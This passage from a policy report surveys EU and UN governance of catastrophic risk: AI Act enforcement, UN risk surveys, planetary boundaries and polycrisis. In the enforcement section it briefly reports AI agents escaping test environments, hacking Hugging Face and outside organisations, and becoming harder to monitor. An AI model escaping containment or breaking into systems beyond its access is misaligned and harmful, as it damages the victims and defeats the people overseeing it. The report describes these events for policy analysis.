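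Their access is easier to demonstrate than their influence. Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, is vice-chair of the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, comes from Cambridge. Journalists now quote CeSIA as a critic. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026 and promised shutdown mechanisms, CeSIA objected that the pledge had no means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The Commission can't fine anyone for breaking the Paris Call, which is separate from the Act.

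### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, as the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Older models have until August 2027 to comply. When the grace period ended, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and restrict access to a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

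The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

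Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. So far, however, the only publicly visible enforcement has been asking questions.

A dispute about the Act's reach may explain some of this caution. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Both summer incidents happened during testing, so lawyers doubt whether the Act applies. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents this doubt as central to the case. The Commission told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*,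 2026).

The text partly supports both sides. Article 55 expressly covers risks from the *development* of a model, and signatories of the Code accept that they should manage risks before release. But if an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose model, Article 55 does not apply to it. The Commission's reading is easiest to defend for a model that later goes on sale and weakest for one that a company only ever uses internally. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about loss of control, because a company's most capable model may spend months inside the company before any customer sees it.

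Later simplification laws have barely changed the systemic-risk rules. The main one, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed other parts of the Act, and the consolidated text of July 2026 keeps the threshold of 10^25. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. The Omnibus also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content depicting people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

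### How systemic risk differs from existential risk

Systemic risk covers much smaller harms than existential risk. Recital 110 includes a chain reaction that affects up to an entire city. A city of a million people is about one eight-thousandth of humanity, while the 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation used "global catastrophic" only for the loss of a tenth of humanity. Widespread discrimination and serious damage to the EU market can also be systemic risks, even if nobody dies.

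In other ways the legal term is narrower. It excludes an asteroid strike or a nuclear war in which AI played no part, however many people die. It probably also excludes a dangerous model that nobody offers in Europe.

The legal framing also avoids the argument about future people. A politician who has never heard of longtermism, or who rejects it, can support duties to prevent an AI-assisted attack on hospitals. Under the Code, scrutiny should rise with the probability and severity of harm, but a company can comply whether it considers only people alive today or everyone who might live in the next million years. This makes the rules easier to defend in a democracy but somewhat less useful for setting priorities. Someone who accepts Ord's ranking would want companies to spend far more effort on loss of control than on manipulation, but the Code puts both on the same mandatory list.

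### Objections to the rules

European companies complain that regulation keeps them from catching up with American and Chinese rivals. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026), an open letter from business leaders and scientists, lists "Simplification over Suffocation" as its first priority, though the complaint is about European regulation generally.

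Defenders of the systemic-risk rules usually reply that only a few very rich companies have to follow them. This reply was stronger in 2024. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The Code allows simpler compliance for smaller companies, and the Commission could raise the threshold. Most European firms that only use AI will never approach it.

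Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty into the law by making systemic risk a flexible legal category. A company can follow the Code carefully and still not know whether the AI Office will agree with it about which risks are acceptable. Meta gave legal uncertainty as a reason for not signing. The drafters reply that AI changes too fast for a fixed list of tests, which is true, but their approach leaves a lot to the judgement of officials.

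Digital-rights groups had the opposite worry, that the Code's attention to catastrophes would crowd out harms people already suffer. Early drafts required every provider to assess large-scale discrimination. The third draft made this optional, and several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested. In the final Code, providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but discrimination is still not among the four risks they must always assess. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, but that both laws overlook some dangers, such as large-scale hallucinations (false statements that models produce) and interactions among many AI systems.

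The digital-rights groups have a stronger case now than they had in 2025. Under the original timetable, it made sense to leave discrimination to the rules for high-risk systems, which let regulators look at how an employer or a bank uses a model. Since the Omnibus, however, the rules on loss of control are enforceable, while those on hiring software won't apply for another year.

People mainly worried about catastrophe consider the rules too weak. Companies write their own risk tiers and run many of the tests themselves. The unit that evaluates models had fewer staff than some AI companies have working on a single product when Stan (2026) counted them in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Soares notes that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The duty to report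 already applied, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks money, expertise and political backing. More staff would help it check companies' claims, but would do less about the problem that Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raised with Soares, that a provider facing a ban can shut down one model and switch to another. A recall also only takes a model off the European market, which would make little difference if the model escaped from a data centre in Texas. The threat of losing European customers therefore has to make companies more careful while they are still building the model.

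### The 2025 preparedness strategy

The AI Act aims to prevent harm from only one technology. The EU's plans for coping with disasters of all kinds are in the Preparedness Union Strategy, which the Commission and the EU's foreign-policy chief presented in March 2025. Its 30 main actions include larger stockpiles, a crisis hub in Brussels and a joint assessment of the threats facing Europe. Its best-known advice is that households should be able to manage on their own for 72 hours.

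The strategy's "all-hazards" approach in principle covers disasters of any size, including pandemics, war and attacks with chemical or nuclear materials, but it is designed for emergencies in which help is on the way. Three days of supplies are useful in a flood or a power cut. After a large nuclear war, soot could cut harvests for years, and the strategy has no plan for feeding Europe through that. Much of it also relies on member states helping one another, which works only if the disaster spares some of them. The joint assessment would be the obvious place to add a scenario in which harvests fail across Europe.

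## Catastrophic risk and future generations at the United Nations

EU law applies only within the EU, but most of the dangers in this field would cross its borders. Soot from a nuclear war in Asia, for example, would dim the sun over Portugal. Several groups have therefore worked through the United Nations, mostly in Geneva, which hosts the UN's European headquarters, its disaster-risk office and diplomatic missions from almost every government. They expected diplomats to be wary of "existential risk" but comfortable with "disaster risk" and "future generations", terms that UN agreements already used.

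### The case for global rules

Protection against extinction is a public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), an Oxford report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, explains why governments tend to spend too little on such goods. A country that reduces a global risk bears the full cost but gets only a small share of the benefit, so each country has a reason to leave the job to others. Most of the people who would benefit also can't vote, because they haven't been born yet.

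Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 billion programme would save 160,000 expected lives, spread evenly across eight billion people. That is $6,250 per life, which is very cheap. But a country of five million would save only 100 of its own people, so if it paid for the whole programme, it would spend $10 million on each of them. If all countries paid in proportion to their populations, its share would be $625,000, or $6,250 for each of the same 100 people.

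The United States, with about 340 million people, would save 6,800 American lives. Even if it paid the entire bill, it would spend about $147,000 per American life saved, well below what its regulators normally accept. Large countries may therefore do some of this work without a treaty. The case for global rules is stronger when a country or company is creating the risk, for example by racing to build a more powerful AI model, because others cannot remove that danger just by paying for a programme.

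The Finnish-funded project collected more than 100 proposals at workshops in Oxford and Helsinki, and over 50 researchers and policymakers helped choose three. These were rules for research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, international exercises for severe engineered pandemics, and more international attention to existential risk. A UN General Assembly resolution was one way to get that attention. The Global Priorities Project thought a resolution would have little direct effect, because most governments would carry on as before. It hoped negotiators could cite the text later, and that diplomats would learn about the subject while arguing over the wording.

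### The Simon Institute

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer, who had started an effective-altruism group in Geneva in 2015, launched the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in March 2021. They named it after Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions with limited time and information. In *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, Stauffer and Seifert (2021) pointed out that longtermist organisations worked on national policy in the United States and Britain, and a little in the EU, but hardly at all on international policy.

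They planned to train officials, introduce them to researchers and study how policymaking works. Unlike the Dutch groups, they wanted to keep a low profile and had no plans to campaign. They put "longterm" in the name because politicians already accepted concern for future generations. They kept effective altruism out of their branding, partly to avoid making the work political.

After a year, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance reported that talk of existential risk often put officials off. Some wanted to discuss only progress. Others thought the proposed solutions relied on a techno-utopian outlook that conflicted with living within the planet's limits. Many wondered why they should worry about unlikely events when so much already happening seemed dangerous. Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine made the conversation easier, because staff could explain how either might have been worse.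 The institute adjusted its language to each audience, speaking of security to one UN body and of development or human rights to another, and admitted that this could cause confusion.

The institute's clearest early success was a series of workshops for more than 30 researchers and policy specialists, held with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Afterwards the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, said they wanted to understand global catastrophic risks better. The institute also hosted a dinner for senior diplomats during a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, which cost $6,000 to $7,000. A grantmaker said the dinner would have been worth about $50,000 to them. This estimate is evidence that people in the field valued the contacts, but not that the dinner made a biological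 attack less likely. A tabletop exercise on pandemics was harder to run because many diplomats would have needed security clearance to take part.

### The 2023 briefing note

The contacts with UNDRR and the Science Council led to a joint briefing note, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023). Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues asked which of the 302 hazards on the UN's standard list could grow into a global or existential catastrophe when enough people are exposed and vulnerable. They surveyed experts on each type of hazard and used 254 of the responses.

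For each hazard, they calculated the share of respondents who thought it could escalate in this way. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict said it could, compared with 38 of 77 (49%) for flash floods. The team left out hazards with fewer than five responses.

The ten hazards with the most agreement were:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
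- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter
- radiation agents
- infrastructure disruption
- hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

Respondents also named climate change and AI, two dangers that were not on the UN's list. Stauffer and colleagues treat both as processes that make other hazards worse, and they also treat AI as an existential risk in its own right.

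The ranking is weak evidence about which hazards matter most, because it measures agreement rather than how likely or deadly a hazard is. A hazard that five out of five people chose would score as high as war, which 26 out of 26 chose. This may be why algal blooms are in the top ten and asteroids are not. Blooms can poison seafood and wipe out fish farms, but the note describes no way for them to kill a tenth of humanity, its threshold for a global catastrophe.

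The note is more useful on what the worst hazards have in common. They tend to grow exponentially, spread from one system to another and overwhelm the usual emergency response. Governments mostly plan for disasters of known frequency and manageable size, so Stauffer and colleagues recommend looking for "circuit-breaker" measures that stop a disaster from growing. Disconnecting part of a power grid before a fault spreads would be a simple example. UNDRR later organised an online session, the *Global Risk Dialogue*, to encourage research on such cascading disasters.

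UNDRR and the Science Council had commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review as background for the note, though it came out only in 2025. Sundaram and Mani found that international bodies mostly govern one hazard at a time. Even in fields with well-developed rules, such as biosecurity and nuclear weapons, it is unclear whether anyone has planned for events large enough to be global catastrophes.

### From *Our Common Agenda* to the Pact for the Future

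On 10 September 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a set of proposals for the future of the UN. It warned of "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" on several fronts. The Simon Institute, then only six months old, did not claim credit for the wording. It credited members of the field's British and American core, namely Toby Ord and staff from the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, with helping to introduce the idea through personal contacts in Guterres's office.

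Guterres's report used the field's terms somewhat differently. In *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, finm and ab (2021) noted that it also called large-scale disinformation an existential risk, which they considered a misuse of the term. They inferred from the report's wording that "future generations" mostly meant people born before about 2100, a group the report projected at 10.9 billion.

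This affects which risks take priority. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of extinction was worse than a 10% chance of losing half of humanity only if more than 32 billion future people counted. If 10.9 billion count, the expected loss from the extinction risk is about 189 million present and future lives, compared with 400 million from the other risk. A diplomat and a longtermist could therefore both sign a text on future generations and still disagree about which risk to address first.

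World leaders considered Guterres's proposals at a summit in September 2024, a year later than planned, and adopted the Pact for the Future, with a Declaration on Future Generations attached. The Pact's opening lines still mention "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but his proposals for institutions were less successful.

| Proposal in 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Declaration on Future Generations | Governments adopted it and agreed to review progress in the UN session that starts in 2028 |
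| Special Envoy for Future Generations | Governments took note of the idea but did not create the post |
| New role for the dormant Trusteeship Council, as a forum for later generations | Governments left the council as it was |
| Emergency Platform, which would bring leaders together in any sufficiently large crisis | Governments asked the Secretary-General to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response to "complex global shocks" |
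| Futures Lab, to study long-term trends and catastrophic risks | UN staff set up a network under this name |
| Global risk report every five years | The UN has produced two |

Neither the Pact nor the Declaration is legally binding on governments. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, except on the UN's internal business, such as its budget and committees. The Assembly can therefore order a meeting in 2028 but can't make any country prepare for a famine. Governments still cared about the wording. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment against interference in countries' domestic affairs, and 143 countries voted not to consider it.

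### The UN Global Risk Reports

For the first Global Risk Report, the United Nations (2024) surveyed more than 1,100 people from governments, business, civil society and academia in 136 countries. Respondents rated the likelihood and severity of 28 risks, and the UN combined these ratings into a score for importance. Failure to act on climate change came first with 37.2, followed by large-scale pollution and false information. Large-scale war was tenth with 32.6, and AI and other frontier technologies were 17th with 31.0.

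The second report, published on 15 September 2026, covers 1,300 people in 155 countries. The biggest change was that large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking by imminence, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). About 36% of respondents expected such a war within a year and 76% within seven years.

War was already tenth in importance, so it could not have risen 16 places on that measure, and the United Nations still puts inaction on climate change first. Some coverage nevertheless made the results sound like a ranking of the worst dangers. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a UN News story, says that war now tops the list of fears. In the first survey, 34% expected large-scale war to seriously harm much of humanity between 2025 and 2031. The 76% cannot be compared directly with that figure, which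 left out people who thought war was already doing so.

Changes in rank can also look bigger than they are. In the first survey, 2.8 points separated ninth place from 20th in importance, so a small shift in opinion could have moved a risk several places. The UN also surveyed a somewhat different range of countries the second time. Still, allAfrica reports that war and geopolitical tension are now among the top ten risks in all seven regions and among the top five in six, up from one in 2024.

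The people surveyed agree with the core about AI more than they used to, and less about pandemics. Their concern about AI rose sharply, and AI entered the top ten risks in Europe and North America. They ranked the UN system's preparedness for it 24th out of 28. Biological risks and new pandemics lost more importance than any other risk on the list and dropped out of the top ten in every region. Anyone who accepts Ord's ranking would find this worrying, since the end of the Covid emergency did not make engineered pathogens harder to produce. Work on these risks could also lose funding, as often happens when an issue gets less attention.

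*Our Common Agenda* had raised hopes of something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess climate research for governments. The Global Risk Reports, however, are opinion surveys, and the UN presents them as snapshots of perception. They don't estimate anyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe, or humanity's chance of recovering from one. They are good evidence of what officials and experts worry about, which is useful to groups that want to persuade them.

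### The AI panel, the Global Dialogue and the Red Lines call

The UN came closer to the IPCC model on AI. The Global Digital Compact, another text attached to the Pact, promised a scientific panel on AI and regular meetings on governing it. The Simon Institute, which had narrowed its focus to AI in 2023, recommended how to design both and ran workshops for the negotiators, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*.

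In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed on the details of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. In an annual report, they summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects without telling governments what to do. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

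The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies, researchers and campaigners together once a year. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel covers military AI, and neither can inspect a company or stop a training run. The panel overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio has led since the British summit at Bletchley. The panel's main advantage is that all UN members had a say in setting it up, including many that were not invited to Bletchley. But an annual report may be too slow for a technology that can change a great deal in a few months.

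CeSIA and The Future Society, two groups from the previous section, worked with a centre at Berkeley to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and staff of leading AI companies. The call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to enforce the agreement. The organisers suggested examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without human approval, but left the choice to governments.

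This vagueness made the call easier to sign. A government worried about mass surveillance and a researcher worried about extinction could both support it, though they might disagree once somebody drafted a treaty. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

### Whether shared language leads to action

The obvious objection to working through the UN is that a few states and companies make the decisions that matter. The United States and Russia hold about 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. The American government has rejected global governance of AI altogether. The UN has also made statements about humanity's survival before. In 1997 UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture, declared that "the very existence of humankind and its environment are threatened". finm and ab found no sign that this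 led to anything concrete.

Even binding agreements often disappoint. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, commits five nuclear powers to disarm, but all five still have nuclear weapons. They are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so each can veto any attempt to enforce that commitment. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking compliance. Sundaram and Mani cite research showing that many countries followed only part of the International Health Regulations or deliberately ignored them.

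Supporters of the UN strategy reply that countries can't negotiate about a problem until they have a common description of it. The Global Priorities Project cites climate change, where experts saw a serious risk in the 1950s, governments set up the IPCC in 1988, and the Paris Agreement followed in 2015. Non-binding language can also become law quickly, as it did when the EU copied the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about losing control of AI.

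In 2013 a UN committee made recommendations that led to the International Asteroid Warning Network. In late 2024 astronomers found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, whose chance of hitting Earth passed 1%, the network's threshold for action. The network shared information with governments and coordinated further observations, which ruled out the danger by April 2025.

But asteroids are an unusually easy case, since nobody makes money from them or needs them for defence. The network also had a clear job to do once an asteroid crossed a numerical threshold. The AI Act's "systemic risk" similarly comes with a threshold, duties for companies and an office that can fine them. The Pact mentions existential risks without defining them or making anybody responsible for them. A shared term is useful preparation for thresholds and duties like those in the AI Act, but it has little effect without them.

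Another difficulty is how long international agreements take. The Paris Agreement came 27 years after the IPCC was founded, and even a narrow ban on blinding laser weapons took 12 years from first proposal to entry into force. That pace might be acceptable for volcanoes but is probably too slow for AI, unless an accident frightens governments into moving faster. In that case, it would help to have a panel and some agreed language in place. The strategy is at least cheap, with the Simon Institute raising only about $156,000 in its first year. Governments will next have a scheduled chance to attach duties to the language on future generations when they review the Declaration in the session that opens in 2028.

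## Planetary boundaries, polycrisis and collapse

Experts surveyed by the UN ranked failure to act on climate change first among 28 risks, but Toby Ord estimated only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Part of this gap comes from different ideas about how a global catastrophe would happen. Researchers in the field's core usually start from a single event, such as the release of an engineered virus. Several groups in Sweden, Germany, Canada and France start from the systems people depend on, such as the climate, farming, trade and finance, and ask how a failure in one could bring down the others.

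### Planetary boundaries

Planetary boundaries are estimated limits on nine Earth-system processes within which human societies can operate safely. Johan Rockström, then head of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, and colleagues proposed them in 2009. The benchmark is the Holocene, the roughly 12,000 years since the last ice age, because people have never built cities in any other conditions. Rockström now directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries*, the institute has used the framework for a yearly assessment since 2024.

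For each process, the scientists choose a measurable variable and set a limit for it. In ocean acidification, seawater absorbs carbon dioxide, becomes more acidic and loses carbonate, which corals and shellfish need for their skeletons and shells. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Ocean acidification* gives the variable as the aragonite saturation state of surface seawater, a measure of how easily animals can form aragonite, a type of calcium carbonate. The limit is a minimum of 80% of the pre-industrial global average. Researchers now put that average at about 3.57, which makes the limit about 2.86. The 2025 assessment put the current average at about 2.84, just below the limit.

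That made ocean acidification the seventh boundary that humanity has crossed, partly because the baseline was revised. In 2023 researchers had put the pre-industrial average at 3.44, which gives a limit of 2.75, so 2.84 would have been on the safe side. Surface water has lost a similar share of its saturation on either baseline, between 17% and 20%.

*Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar and Rockström, 2026) reports that seven of the nine planetary boundaries are still crossed. Climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and synthetic substances are in the high-risk zone, while land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are at increasing risk, according to *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026). All seven are further past their limits than ever before. *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (We Don't Have Time, 2026)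 reports that the other two, ozone depletion and aerosols (fine particles in the air), have improved over the past decade, though the global average for aerosols can hide unsafe levels in some regions.

Smithsonian magazine's *Earth Is on the Brink of Breaching a Seventh of Nine* notes that a boundary is different from a tipping point and that recovery after crossing a boundary is possible. "Seven of nine" is therefore not a countdown to collapse, though people often read it as one. The count also gives a small overshoot the same weight as a large one. The ocean is less than 1% past its limit, whereas carbon dioxide has risen by more than twice the 70 parts per million that the climate boundary of 350 allows above the pre-industrial level.

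The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, objected in 2012 that six of the nine processes have no global tipping point. Clearing a forest in Brazil, for example, does not push farmland in Ukraine past a tipping point. Defenders of the framework reply that the processes interact, so that a dying forest releases carbon, which warms the oceans and melts ice. This is a good reason to watch all nine together, but the framework was never meant to estimate how likely the damage is to kill a tenth of humanity.

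### Polycrisis

The nine processes in the planetary boundaries framework do not include debt, war or grain prices. Researchers who want to include these often speak of a polycrisis, a word that the French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern used in the 1990s.

To count as a polycrisis, entangled crises must do more harm together than they would separately, which is a demanding test. If H(A) is the harm from one crisis alone, H(B) the harm from another, and H(A, B) the harm when they are entangled, a polycrisis requires

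H(A, B) > H(A) + H(B)

Suppose that a harvest failure alone would kill 2 million people and a financial crash alone would kill 1 million. If both happen, governments can no longer borrow money to import grain, and 5 million people die, then the interaction between the two crises caused 2 million of those deaths. Researchers can only work this out if they have estimates of what each crisis would have done alone, and they rarely do. Without those estimates, it's hard to tell a polycrisis from separate crises that happen to coincide.

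The Cascade Institute in British Columbia, founded by the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, has the most developed account of how a polycrisis builds up. Its September 2025 report divides the process into stresses, triggers and crises. A stress is a slow pressure that researchers can track for years as it weakens a system's ability to cope. A trigger is a fast event that pushes the weakened system into crisis, meaning sudden and harmful disorder. The report, which the World Academy of Art and Science summarises in *The Risk Landscape Chart*, identifies 14 stresses affecting nine vital global systems. The 14 stresses include climate heating, toxic pollution, the spread of animal diseases to people and diverging population trends.

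The food and debt crisis of 2022 fits this model fairly well. The stresses were in place before it began. Russia and Ukraine supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports, Europe relied heavily on Russian gas, which is also a raw material for fertiliser, and the pandemic had left many poor countries deep in debt. The trigger was Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February, which closed Ukraine's Black Sea ports.

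World food prices reached a record in March 2022. More than 20 governments then restricted food exports to protect their own people, which made food scarcer and more expensive for everyone else. Gas and fertiliser prices also rose. As inflation spread, central banks in rich countries raised interest rates and the dollar strengthened, so poor countries had to pay more for imports and debts. Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency and defaulted in May, for the first time in its history. In July protesters stormed the residence of the president, who fled the country. Worldwide, the number of people facing acute hunger rose from 193 million in 2021 to 258 million in 2022, though some of the increase came from counting more countries.

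The global chain only partly explains Sri Lanka's collapse. The government had cut taxes in 2019 and banned imported chemical fertiliser in 2021, which ruined a rice harvest before the war in Ukraine began. Egypt bought most of its wheat from Russia and Ukraine and, like Sri Lanka, was short of foreign currency, but it avoided default with help from the International Monetary Fund and the Gulf states. That outcome would have been hard to predict by tracking slow-moving stresses.

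The Cascade Institute argues that events become triggers only because accumulated stresses have already eroded a system's resilience. Researchers could test this by measuring the stresses first and then predicting which shocks will do serious damage. If they look for the stresses only after a crisis, the claim is close to true by definition. The claim can't hold for every shock, since a ten-kilometre asteroid would devastate even a very resilient civilisation.

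The 2022 crisis was also much smaller than a global catastrophe. The 65 million extra people were hungry, and most survived, whereas the loss of a tenth of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths. The chain shows that crises can spread between food, energy and finance within months. It is weaker evidence that they would keep growing until civilisation failed, because governments reopened some Ukrainian ports, prices fell and the spread slowed.

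### The Global Challenges Foundation's five risks

The Swedish financial analyst László Szombatfalvy founded the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012 to study global risks and improve how countries govern them. The foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, released in December 2025, covers five risks: catastrophic climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. It opens with an essay on planetary boundaries by Rockström and Fatima Denton, who directs a United Nations University institute for natural resources in Africa.

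The Global Challenges Foundation used to work much more like the core. Its 2015 report, *Global Challenges*, which Dennis Pamlin wrote with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went through twelve risks one by one. For most of them it gave a probability of the worst outcome, including a range of 0 to 10% for AI over a century. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023) still had chapters on pandemics, supervolcanoes and AI in general, but the 2026 edition has none of these.

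In the AI chapter, the political scientist Denise Garcia describes software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. An army with such software can act faster, so its rivals adopt similar systems to keep up. Commanders on all sides then have less time to think and rely more on the software's advice. If the software misreads an unfamiliar situation, or somebody hacks it, one side may attack in response to a threat that doesn't exist. Garcia considers AI in the command of nuclear weapons the gravest danger, partly because it could make false alarms more likely.

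The foundation doesn't explain why it covers only military AI. The most likely reason is that it wants better global governance, and military AI is governed less than other AI. According to the report, most efforts to govern AI concern civilian uses, while states have agreed only on voluntary principles for military ones. In 2024, 165 countries voted for a non-binding UN resolution on military AI and two voted against. Military AI also connects directly to nuclear war, another of the five risks.

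Even so, the choice leaves out the danger that the core ranks first, which is losing control of an AI system with aims of its own. Garcia worries instead about people losing control of a war they started. An AI company could lose control of a model without any army involved. The omission was easier to defend in December 2025 than it is now, after the AI break-outs of summer 2026.

Asteroids make a good contrast because, as the foundation's staff point out, a 1% chance of impact sets off a coordinated international response, while nothing comparable exists for a collapse of the Atlantic currents that help keep Europe warm. They think such a collapse is far more likely. The comparison is a bit unfair, because asteroids are such an easy case politically. They are also an odd choice on probability alone. Astronomers have already found more than 96% of those over a kilometre wide, and Ord put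 the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids or comets at about 1 in a million, far below the figure for engineered pandemics.

### Collapse in France and Germany

In 2015 Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens published *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How everything can collapse") and named a new field, collapsology. It studies the collapse of industrial civilisation and what might follow, using ecology, energy research, economics, psychology and, by Servigne and Stevens's own account, intuition. They borrow their definition of collapse from Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister, who describes it as the process after which most people can no longer get necessities such as water, food, housing and energy at a reasonable cost from services regulated by law.

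Collapse in this sense is less severe than extinction, and a population could recover from it. Servigne and Stevens argue that industrial society depends on fossil fuels and growth, that both will run into physical limits, and that close connections between finance, supply chains and infrastructure will spread the damage. They rely partly on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study in which population and industry rose, overshot the planet's resources and fell. Unlike most researchers in the core, collapsologists tend to treat the catastrophe as something to prepare for, emotionally as well as practically, because they think it is too late to prevent.

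French writers who predict collapse have reached a large audience. In a 2019 poll for the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a French think tank, 65% of French respondents agreed that civilisation as we know it would collapse in the coming years, compared with 52% of Americans and 39% of Germans. The evidence for the writers' timing is weak. Yves Cochet wrote that a global collapse was possible from 2020, probable by 2025 and certain by about 2030, but at the end of 2026 most people in France still have water, food and electricity. The philosophers Catherine and Raphaël Larrère objected that certainty about collapse discourages political action that could avert it.

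Heidelberg University's Käte Hamburger Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies, which opened in 2021 with German government funding, makes no such forecasts. The literary scholar Robert Folger and the archaeologist Thomas Meier set it up to study how people have imagined, lived through and come to terms with the end of their world. Historians, theologians and film scholars work there alongside scientists. One of its main ideas is that an apocalypse usually ends the institutions and ways of life of one particular world, and that other people carry on afterwards.

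The European conquest of the Americas is the clearest case. Geographers at University College London estimate that about 56 million Indigenous people, roughly a tenth of humanity at the time, had died by 1600, mostly from disease. This would meet the Global Challenges Foundation's old threshold for a global catastrophe, though the deaths were spread over a century. Disease, war, slavery and famine made one another worse, which supports the systems view. But the Heidelberg centre's approach is more useful for understanding what people lose in a catastrophe, and whose losses later generations forget, than for deciding which catastrophe to prevent next.

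### The 2026 horizon scan

A horizon scan is an organised search for possible future problems that few people are working on. The journal *One Earth* published a large one on global catastrophic risk in November 2026. Cremades (2026), one of its 30 authors, says the team looked for emerging or neglected contributors to an event that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt systems such as food, energy or government.

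The work itself dates from 2024. Florian Jehn, who took part, describes the method in *What could go wrong?* The organisers asked 32 scientists to submit issues they thought were being overlooked. The scientists submitted 96, and the group cut these to the 15 that most members considered most important. Cremades counts five issues that centre on AI and six on climate change. The last column of the table shows the most likely way to sort them.

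| Rank | Issue | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI in nuclear weapons systems | AI |
| 2 | States too weak to provide services or handle crises | Other |
| 3 | Cascading failures of the global food system | Climate |
| 4 | Displacement of people by climate change | Climate |
| 5 | Uncertain future of the ocean's uptake of carbon | Climate |
| 6 | Declining ability to work out what is true | Other |
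| 7 | More powerful surveillance states | AI |
| 8 | AI in bioengineering arms races | AI |
| 9 | Collapse of truth because of AI | AI |
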